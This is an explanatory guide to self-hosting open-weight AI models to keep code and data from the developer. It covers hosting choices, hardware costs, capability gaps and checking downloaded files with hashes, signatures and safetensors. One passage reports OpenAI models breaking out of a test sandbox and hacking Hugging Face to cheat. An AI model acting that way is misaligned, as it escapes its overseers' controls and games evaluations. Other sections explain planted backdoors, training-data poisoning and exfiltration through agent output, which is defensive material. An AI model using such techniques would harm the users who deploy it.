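# Running open-weight AI models on your own machines to keep data and code from the model's developer

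## What self-hosting changes between a model's user and its developer

Self-hosting an AI model means running it on machines the user controls, owned or rented, instead of sending requests to the company that trained it. This is possible only with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. A company that self-hosts can ask the model about client contracts, unreleased products or source code without showing any of it to the developer. The model behaves as it did before the move because the downloaded weights determine its behaviour.

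A language model consists mostly of its weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes them as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information. R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has 671 billion of them. Most models called open come with only the weights, as Luong notes, so a user can run, test and modify the model but cannot see the data it was trained on. A fully open-source release would also include that data and the code. The developer of a closed model does not publish the weights, and customers can use the model only through an interface that the developer provides or approves.

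Weights do nothing until a program called an inference server loads them from disk into memory and uses them to answer requests. The server splits the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns the tokens into numbers and passes those through layers of arithmetic with the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

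An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Software around the model carries out the commands in its output and adds the results to the text the model reads next. Several Chinese developers build their models for this kind of work. Luong describes models from MiniMax that edit several files, compile the code, run it, fix the errors and browse the web.

### One prompt, two routes

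A programmer at a payroll company might ask a coding assistant why a function miscalculates overtime. If the assistant relies on a service hosted by the model's developer, it collects the question, the file with the function, some related files and the earlier conversation, then encrypts them and sends them to the developer's servers. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the data on the way, but the servers decrypt it because the model works on readable text. The developer then has the code and, after sending a reply, may keep the prompt in its logs for as long as its policy and the law allow.

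These bundles can be large. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* that DeepSeek's V3 model accepts up to 100,000 words per request, and that a start-up whose internal coding assistant uses DeepSeek's hosted service sends pieces of its codebase with every call. If one of the related files contains a database password, the call sends that password too.

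To self-host the model, the payroll company downloaded the weights some weeks earlier and loaded them into an inference server on its own network. The assistant collects the same bundle and sends it to that server, where the model runs the same computation and gives roughly the same reply. The company keeps the logs on its own disks and decides who may read them and when to delete them. The developer takes no part in the exchange. Normally it can see only the original download, which may have raised a public counter on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

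Answering a prompt does not alter the weights either. After a model has processed a million lines of payroll code, its weights are still identical to those the company downloaded. Fine-tuning, which means further training on the user's own examples, does alter the weights and leaves traces of those examples in them.

### Three kinds of reach

A developer can receive its users' data, control the service they depend on, and influence their work through behaviour it has already trained into the weights. Self-hosting affects each of these differently.

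The terms a developer writes largely determine what it may do with the data it receives. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025), a law firm's reading of DeepSeek's policy, found broad rights to use what people typed to train and improve the company's technology, and to share information with advertising and analytics partners or with the other side in a merger or sale. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that users in Europe who opened the chatbot sent data directly to Chinese servers, with no European DeepSeek office collecting it first and then exporting it. A self-hosting user sends the developer no prompts, so these terms have nothing to apply to.

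A developer that controls the service can replace the model without changing its web address, raise the price, refuse a customer or switch the model off, even after customers have come to rely on it. A government can also force the developer to restrict access. On 12 June 2026, the American developer Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that general access to Fable 5 returned at the end of the month.

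Once a company has downloaded a model, the developer cannot recall or change that copy, but it still controls the next version. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes new licences from Chinese developers that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Under either change, a self-hosting company could keep running the model it already has, though that model would become outdated and the company would still have to honour its original licence.

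Self-hosting a model does not change the behaviour trained into its weights, because copying the file leaves the numbers in it unchanged. The model will still refuse to discuss the same topics and tend to use the same programming libraries. It would also keep any backdoor, a behaviour planted to appear only under a chosen condition. Fedasiuk argues that a model with a backdoor could pass the leading safety benchmarks, because the tests would be unlikely to include the input that triggers it. Other companies also adapt downloaded models, rename them and build them into products. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that these products carry the original training without disclosing where it came from.

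### Why weights need other software to reach a network

A model with a planted instruction to steal secrets could not send them to its developer on its own. Its weights are numbers in a file, and the calculation that uses them only chooses the next token. To open a network connection, a program has to request one from the operating system, and the calculation makes no such request. A self-hosted model trained to leak passwords could write a password and the address of a server abroad into its reply, but on a screen that shows plain text, the programmer would just see some odd characters.

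Apart from any randomness in picking tokens, the model's output depends only on its weights and the text so far. The model has no access to the date or to details of the company's network unless some software writes them into that text. Any cue that triggers a planted behaviour must therefore be in the prompt too, for example as a name, a topic or a date.

A model's output can send data out once software acts on it. Some chat pages load images automatically, so if a reply contains an image address, the browser contacts that address, which can itself contain part of the conversation. An agent can send out much more. If the model writes a command that uploads a folder and the agent software runs it, the folder's contents leave the user's machines, even though the weights only produced text. Generated code that a programmer pastes into a product can do the same later, when the product runs.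 A model file that is close to harmless behind a plain chat window can therefore be dangerous when its output reaches a command line with internet access.

The argument is also limited to the weights. A model download often includes small programs, and the inference server is ordinary software that can make network connections. Either could send data out, whatever the weights contain.

### Espionage, sabotage and who might be behind them

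Espionage here means getting the user's data, code or credentials to the developer or to someone acting with it. Sabotage means deliberately making the model's work harmful or defective for the user. Self-hosting does far more against espionage than against sabotage, because only espionage needs a route out of the user's machines. Suppose a model leaves out a permission check whenever it writes code for a certain kind of customer. Once installed, that code leaves the customer's system insecure, even if the system has no outside connection. Sabotage can also make espionage easier, since an attacker who knows about the missing check can use it later to break in and take data.

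Sabotage is also hard to recognise because models make mistakes. A missing permission check looks the same whether somebody planted it or the model learned it from careless code in its training data, and the user seldom has any evidence of intent. The payroll company would make the same repair in either case, but the cause matters a good deal when it decides whether to keep using the model.

A backdoor can come from the developer or from a third party. A dishonest developer can train it into the model before release. A third party can alter an honest developer's files and upload them again, perhaps under a similar name. Third-party tampering is easier to check for, because the user can compare the download's hash with that of the developer's release. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. This check can't detect a backdoor that the developer put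 in, because the released file already contains it.

Signs of tampering are common on public sites. Fedasiuk cites the security company Protect AI, which by April 2025 had flagged 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. A flag from a scanner does not prove an attack, and the count is weak evidence of what developers do. Outsiders can also compromise a model through an honest developer, by planting documents on the web that the developer then collects as training data. The developer would publish the compromised model in good faith, with a valid hash.

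### Why the question became pressing

Chinese developers now supply much of the world's open-weight AI. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models, while American models had 723 million. In February 2026, 70% of new fine-tuned or otherwise adapted models were based on Chinese models, up from 10% in November 2023. Hugging Face (2026), using broader data from its platform, attributed 41% of the past year's downloads to Chinese models, the largest share of any country.

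Alibaba's figures are even higher, at 3 billion downloads in six months and more than 300,000 derivatives, according to Rai (2026) in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Hugging Face found 151,448 Qwen derivatives that August, in a count quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba's download total averages 500 million a month, over three times what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February, so either downloads grew very steeply or Alibaba counts something broader.

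It is harder to say how much of this is self-hosting. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model file as a download, so automated test systems that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the totals. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of downloads. The count can also be too low, because a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of employees may appear as a single download. Their other measure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosted models. The Chinese share of its open-model traffic rose from 2.8% to over 70% in 14 months, but those prompts left the user's machines. Both measures show the same trend, and confidential business use is certainly part of it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool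 Cursor among the adopters. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the models' appeal to low cost, easy customisation and performance that competes with leading American systems.

A Chinese statute makes this spread a security question for many Western governments. Article 7 of the *National Intelligence Law* (2017) provides that "any organization or citizen shall support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law. According to China Justice Observer's summary, the statute also allows intelligence departments to use necessary means to work both inside and outside the country. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, written within a month of the law's enactment, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". Fedasiuk argues that because a Chinese developer holds its customers' prompts and the state can require the developer's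 help, a company that types its contracts and code into the hosted service is in effect placing them in a database that the Chinese government can open.

The argument rests on a legal duty. Fedasiuk cites no case in which a developer handed over prompts, and the phrase "in accordance with the law" leaves room to dispute how far the duty goes. A cautious company may still reasonably decide not to wait for a case, since such handovers would be secret. Self-hosting answers this argument because a developer cannot hand over prompts it never received. It does not answer a broader version, in which the state asks a developer to train something into a model before release. Article 7 does not limit assistance to handing over records, so a strong reading would allow such a request, but the wording is not evidence that anyone has made one.

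Data on a hosted service can also leak without any government involvement. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz checked DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open and query from a browser without a password. It held more than a million log entries, dating back to 6 January, including plain-text chat histories and secret keys. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database (Fortune, 2025). Such carelessness could occur at a company in any country. Conversations that people had with DeepSeek's models on their own machines were not in those logs.

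Users outside the United States can have the same concerns about American developers. The June 2026 order against Anthropic applied specifically to foreign nationals, wherever they were, and the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had also begun to require 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5, which it said would help it investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards. To settle the dispute, the company promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, in Bove's account. A hospital in Germany or a bank in Brazil might find these measures reasonable and still prefer not to depend on models subject to them. Anthropic does not publish the weights of these models, so such a user would have to self-host a different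 model and decide how far to trust its developer.

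## Choose where to run the model and whose model to run

A company can use an open-weight model through the developer's hosted service or another company's, or it can load the weights onto rented machines, machines it owns, or machines with no outside connection. The choice determines who can read the prompts and who can change the model. It also determines most of the cost, which limits how capable a model the company can run.

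### Who can read the prompts and who can change the model

| Where the model runs | Who can read prompts | Who can change the model | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's hosted service | The developer, and governments with power over it | The developer | The developer, for everything |
| Another company's hosted service | The hosting company, and governments with power over it | The hosting company | The host, for handling data and running the model it advertises; the developer, for the training |
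| Rented machines | The user's administrators, and cloud staff able to inspect memory | The user, and cloud staff with the same access | The cloud company; the developer, for the training |
| Owned machines | The user's administrators | The user's administrators | Hardware and software suppliers; the developer, for the training |
| Machines with no outside connection | The user's administrators | The user's administrators, with files that staff carry in | The same suppliers, and whoever carries files in and out; the developer, for the training |

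Switching from the developer's service to another host is enough to keep prompts from the developer, provided that the host runs the weights itself. Some services only forward requests to other servers, which may include the developer's own. In ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?*, Assaf Morag, a researcher at the security company Flare, lists what to find out: where the model runs, what data leaves the company, who operates the machines, how updates arrive and whether anyone can audit the model independently.

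A host can also change the model's settings or compress its weights to save memory, and the customer sees only the replies. Researchers who test models with secret questions often choose outside hosts that promise to keep no data. *How far behind are open models* raises the possibility that some of these hosts serve a degraded version, which would make open models look worse than they are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, avoided this problem by downloading Chinese weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), tests through a hosted service might give different results, especially on security. A company that tries a model on a hosted service should therefore repeat its tests on the copy it installs.

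On rented machines, the user installs the inference server, keeps the logs and decides when to update. The cloud company still owns the hardware and controls the software that divides it among customers, so its administrators could in principle copy the contents of memory, and a court could order them to. If the user owns the machines, no cloud company is involved, but the user has to do all of its work. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running the model locally has to manage access, logging, monitoring and security testing itself. A small firm that neglects its updates may well expose more on its own server than on one run by a competent cloud company.

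Disconnected machines protect best against espionage but are the least convenient. Staff have to carry in every update, and a coding assistant can't look up documentation or install a missing library. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes a Chinese military procurement record for a project that was to run models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

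### What encrypted memory adds on rented machines

A model works on readable text, so prompts normally sit unencrypted in a rented machine's memory. The cloud company's hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several customers, can access that memory. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell server chips that block this access using a technology called confidential computing. The main processor encrypts each customer's memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copies the memory through the hypervisor gets only encrypted data.

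Large models also need graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 and its successors have a matching mode, which encrypts prompts and weights as they travel from the main processor to the graphics processor and prevents the hypervisor from reading the graphics processor's memory.

The user needs proof that a machine in somebody else's building is running this way, and a check called attestation provides it. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it loads and signs a report containing that hash, using a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The user's computer then checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. It sends the key that decrypts the weights, or opens a connection for prompts, only if the signature is valid and the hashes match. If a cloud employee had swapped in an altered inference server, the hash would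 differ and the check would fail. A hosting company can offer attestation too, but its customers gain little unless they can run the check themselves.

With encrypted memory, users can trust the cloud company's staff less, but they have to trust the chip maker more. Encrypted memory is also still vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory chips to recover secret keys from recent Intel and AMD hardware, including keys used for attestation. Somebody has to open the server to attach the device, so the attack matters most to users who suspect the cloud company itself or a government that can enter its buildings. Encrypted memory also doesn't stop an inference server running inside the protected area from sending prompts to an outside address.

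### How much hardware a current model needs

The weights have to fit in the graphics processors' memory. A rough estimate of their size is:

memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

For example, GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, has 753 billion parameters, according to its model card. The weights take up about 1,506 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 753 at one byte. These figures include parameters used for only some tokens, because the server has to have every parameter ready.

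Storing each weight in fewer bytes rounds it, which can make the model worse. One byte per weight seems safe for GLM-5.3. CAISI ran the one-byte version of GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. To check that rounding hadn't made the model worse, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Half a byte per weight is also common, but a company should test such a version on its own tasks before relying on it.

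CAISI used Nvidia's H200, among other processors. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and suppliers usually sell them in servers of eight, with 1,128 gigabytes in total. The table adds Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | Fewest H200s that hold them | In servers of eight |
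|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 2 | 1,506 GB | 11 | Two |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 753 GB | 6 | One |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.5 | 377 GB | 3 | Half of one |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 2,800 GB | 20 | Three |
| Kimi K3 | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 10 | Two |

A bigger model is not always worth the extra machines. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests. Kimi K3 had the same score with nearly four times as many parameters.

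The server also needs memory for each conversation, because it stores intermediate results for every token to avoid recomputing them. The amount per token varies widely between model designs. At 100 kilobytes per token, a coding session of 100,000 tokens takes 10 gigabytes. GLM-5.3, stored at one byte per parameter, leaves 375 gigabytes free on a server with eight H200s. After setting aside 75 gigabytes for the inference software, the payroll company from the earlier example could run about 30 such sessions at once. That might serve 200 programmers, if no more than 15% are waiting for a reply at the same moment.

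Prices change quickly, so these figures are assumptions to be replaced with current quotes. At $4 per processor per hour, renting the server costs $32 an hour, or about $280,000 a year, which comes to $1,400 per programmer. If the same server costs $350,000 to buy and draws ten kilowatts at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity adds about $13,000 a year, and buying becomes cheaper than renting after roughly 16 months. This estimate leaves out staff, floor space and a backup server, any of which could make that take considerably longer.

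Self-hosting often costs more than headlines about cheap Chinese AI suggest, because they usually refer to hosted prices. Sai Molige of the security company Forescout told ITPro that Chinese models cost 60% to 90% less to run. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2 on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, the average task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. AISI estimated that a long agent run of 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2. To match that hosted price, the payroll company's rented server would have to process about 70 million tokens an hour around the clock. Two hundred programmers are unlikely to keep it that busy, especially since they don't work at night. The company would be paying extra for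 confidentiality, and it should judge whether that is worth the expense.

### How far open models trail the best closed ones

The best models come from developers that do not publish their weights, so a self-hosting company also gives up some capability. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI assigned each model a capability θ and each test question a difficulty δ. It estimated these numbers from the test results, modeling the chance that model *i* solves question *j* as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a question's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then compared V4 Pro's release date with that of GPT-5, the American model with a similar capability. The best model in the comparison, GPT-5.5, had more than twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given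 task.

Later results show a somewhat smaller gap. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. Epoch AI, a research group that uses different tests, found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

The gap in hacking skill matters to companies that want a model to find weaknesses in their own software. AISI measured it at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from the company behind GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model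 from five months earlier.

Kimi K3 did less well in a longer test. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models.

The gap between models varies widely by task, which a lag measured in months doesn't show. On a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and GPT-5.5 at 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. PortBench is closer to what a software company would ask of a model, and no developer could have trained on its questions.

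Developers' own figures tend to make their models look better than independent tests do. By DeepSeek's account, V4 Pro matched American models that were two months old at the time, while CAISI found that it matched one that was eight months old. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate how far open models lag by almost a factor of two. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 call for the same caution. They put it slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 on one test of command-line work (88.2 to 88.0) and slightly behind on a test of software engineering (66.9 to 69.7). A company choosing a model would learn more from testing it on fifty of the company's own past tasks, with answers it already knows, than from these scores.

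### When a weaker model is enough

Airbnb's experience shows that the gap can matter little for routine work. According to IANS, the company told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none. The House committees criticise the practice but accept that American hosting makes it much less likely that guests' data will go directly to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the servers belong to a service provider, so Airbnb still has to trust that provider with its guests' messages.

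For narrow tasks, a small model with extra training can match the best ones. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, by Airbnb engineers Gibson and Elmalaha, describes a classifier that checks whether content breaks the company's rules on transparent pricing. Airbnb's software calls it thousands of times a minute and needs each answer within 200 milliseconds. The engineers fine-tuned an open-weight model with about two billion effective parameters and compared it with much larger models on 10,000 examples. The small model matched the quality of the leading closed models, answering in under 100 milliseconds at about 1% of the cost. The engineers ran the open-weight models in the comparison on a single graphics card. By the formula above, even a 12-billion-parameter model needs only 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so this kind of work can run on a much smaller machine than the payroll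 company's server.

Sometimes the strongest model is unusable for a task because its provider's safeguards block the request. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help with the attackers' logs and first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the logs contained live attack commands, so the requests were blocked by the provider's safeguards, which could not tell an investigator from an attacker.

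The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own hardware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's analysis agents used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened, list the credentials the attackers had touched, and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. The logs, which contained stolen credentials, never left the company's systems. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best models, but it did the job because it was available and would answer the team's requests.

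SC Media quotes the company advising other defenders to have a capable self-hosted model vetted and ready before an incident. This is sensible, because a security team in the middle of a break-in has no time to rent processors, check a download of several hundred gigabytes and find out whether the model can read its logs. The case is evidence that GLM-5.2 was useful and that the data stayed in-house, but it provides little evidence about whether the model is free of planted behaviour, since nobody was testing for that.

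### Whose model to run

The developer's nationality matters to a self-hosting company mainly because it may affect what the developer trained into the weights and whether the next version will be available. Companies that would rather avoid Chinese developers have had few strong alternatives. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the House report cites a recent ranking in which the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

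The choice has since widened. On 1 December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative. The French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 needs about 1,000 gigabytes and would just fit on the payroll company's server, leaving room for far fewer conversations than GLM-5.3 would.

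Choosing a weaker model because its developer seems more trustworthy means accepting more ordinary mistakes, and thieves can exploit an accidental security hole in a payroll system just as they can a planted one. If two models do equally well on a company's own tasks, it makes sense to use the one from the developer it trusts more. If the trusted model is clearly worse, the company has to weigh that model's extra errors, which it can count, against a risk of sabotage that it can only suspect. The choice will depend on who might want to harm the company and how carefully the company checks the model's work.

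A product sold under one company's brand may contain another company's model. Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model that Moonshot trained in China. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Many Cursor customers presumably didn't know the model's origin before then. A buyer with a policy on whose models it can use should ask every supplier to name the base model in writing.

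Companies can also make it easier to switch models later. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it had spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. It could replace the models in most of these uses almost immediately, but one model, embedded in a larger system, would take up to six months. Before building a model that deeply into a product, a company would do well to test a second model in the same system and keep the results, so that it knows what a switch would involve.

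Worry about a developer's influence extends to domestic companies. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026).

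The courts have not all agreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it had lost. The government's argument also rests on what a developer is able to do, which is much easier to show than that it has done anything. Any customer of a hosted model could make the same argument about its supplier. Self-hosting addresses the part of the argument about later changes to the model, but not the part about its training.

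## Check the downloaded files before running them

A model download is a folder of files, only some of which hold weights. Others define how text is split into tokens, set the model's options or format conversations for the model, and a few downloads also include program code. An attacker can do harm by altering any of these files, so a company should check the whole folder before loading any of it on a server with access to company data.

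### What a download contains

Hugging Face calls a model's online folder a repository. The manual for its download tool, *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, shows the repository of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Eleven of the 26 files hold weights in various formats and total 5.6 gigabytes, but a user needs only one of the eleven. Most of the other files are small text files.

| Part | What it does | What tampering could do | Check |
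|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine the model's replies | Change its behaviour or, in some formats, run code on loading | Compare hashes; accept only formats that hold data |
| Tokenizer | Turns text into token numbers and back | Alter words on the way in or out | Compare hashes |
| Configuration | Gives the model's dimensions and settings | Change settings or point to outside code | Compare hashes; look for references to code |
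| Chat template | Arranges messages into the text the model reads | Add hidden instructions | Compare with the developer's template |
| Program code | Runs designs that the inference server doesn't support | Anything the account running it can do | Refuse it or review it |
| Model card | Tells people how to use the model | Persuade someone to run a malicious script | Follow the company's own installation steps |

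*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists adapters among the parts that attackers can tamper with. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, and it needs the same checks as the model.

### Start from the developer's own repository

On 7 May 2026, the most popular new repository on Hugging Face was an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. Its model card was nearly identical to OpenAI's and linked to the real documentation, but it told users to run a script that came with the download. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The security company HiddenLayer found the fake and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

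The repository got about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer concluded that these numbers were almost certainly inflated, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names following two patterns that looked auto-generated. Hugging Face removed the fake repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories from another account with nearly the same script, including supposed copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro and a Qwen model.

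Popularity is therefore poor evidence that a repository is genuine. A safer way to find the right one is to follow the link from the developer's website and compare the account name letter by letter. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the fake repository's script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it.

Estimates of how many uploads are malicious vary widely. The company JFrog found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, according to *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, a paper by Verma and Patel for the security company Trend Micro. Protect AI's scanner had flagged files in 51,700 models. The companies used different methods, but the gap suggests that scanners flag far more models than turn out to be dangerous.

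### Fix one version and compare hashes

Hugging Face's tool downloads the latest version of a repository by default, so two engineers who download the same model a week apart can get different files. Each version has a long identifier called a commit hash, and passing that hash to the tool's `--revision` option downloads that exact version. The company should record the full hash, because a label such as "main" or "v1.0" can later point to a different version.

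The command `hf cache verify` then computes a hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the one on the site. At a gigabyte a second, checking the 1,506 gigabytes of GLM-5.3 would take about 25 minutes. By default, the command only warns about missing or extra files. A company should use the options in the manual that turn these warnings into errors, because an unexpected script in the folder deserves at least as much attention as an altered one.

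A match shows that the local files are the same as those on the site. If an intruder took over the developer's account and replaced a file, the site would display the new file's hash, and the hashes would still match. Verma and Patel note that in 2023 Wiz found exposed access tokens and weak isolation between users on Hugging Face's systems, so such an attack is plausible. Getting the expected hash from a second place, such as the developer's website, helps guard against this. Several Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, a model-sharing site run by Alibaba, and an intruder would have to alter both sites to make their hashes agree.

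### Verify a signature where one exists

A digital signature connects the files to a secret key that only the publisher should hold. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a whole model. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file, writes the hashes into a list and signs the list with the secret key. The user's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature with the matching public key. One signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer, so changing any of them makes the check fail. An intruder who controls the hosting site can replace the files and the list but can't produce a valid signature without the secret key.

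According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company signs every model in its NGC catalogue this way. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the standard, says that Google's Kaggle site is adopting it too. Verma and Patel found that publishers elsewhere rarely sign models. A missing signature is therefore not evidence of tampering, and when there is none, the user has to rely on the hashes.

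The user also has to know whose signature it is. When Google (2025) released the signing software, it described the aim as letting users verify that a model is exactly the one its developers created. That works only if the developers signed the model. NVIDIA's instructions use Meta's Llama 3.1 as their example, and a valid signature on that copy shows that NVIDIA published it, so the user still has to trust NVIDIA to have copied Meta's model faithfully. Following the instructions, the user also downloads NVIDIA's public certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so an intruder there might replace both. A cautious user would keep the first certificate and investigate if a later one differs.

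Hugging Face has an older method in which a developer signs each change to a repository with a personal key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that such a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that the file is safe.

### Use a file format that can't run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving data to a file, and PyTorch, a widely used AI library, adopted it as the default for weights. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which Python carries out in order when it loads the file. Some instructions import a Python function by name, and others call that function with values from the file.

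In a legitimate model file, these calls rebuild tables of weights. Python's ordinary loader does not restrict them to that purpose, so a malicious file can call a function that runs any code stored alongside the weights. This code runs as soon as the file loads and can do anything the loading program is allowed to do. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) shows an example that tries to delete everything on the machine, and lists other ways of saving a model that carry the same risk, including joblib, dill and HDF5.

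Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that a safetensors file has a header of at most 100 megabytes that describes each table of weights, followed only by raw numbers. The loader reads the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. An outside security audit, reported in EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, supported the design. An attacker could still exploit a programming error in the loader but would have to find one, whereas pickle runs code by design.

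Attackers can also hide a malicious program in the last binary digits of the weights, which hardly affects the model. Verma and Patel describe a 2021 demonstration of this called EvilModel. A program hidden this way in a safetensors file does nothing unless other software extracts and runs it.

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face, so a company can usually choose it and skip the other copies. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (September 2025) still described pickle files as a pervasive problem. If a model exists only as a pickle, the simplest choice is to reject it. A company that badly needs the model can convert it on a disposable machine with no secrets or network connection, then copy out only the safetensors file. Trail of Bits' tool, Fickling, makes the conversion safer by blocking any import that is not on an approved list.

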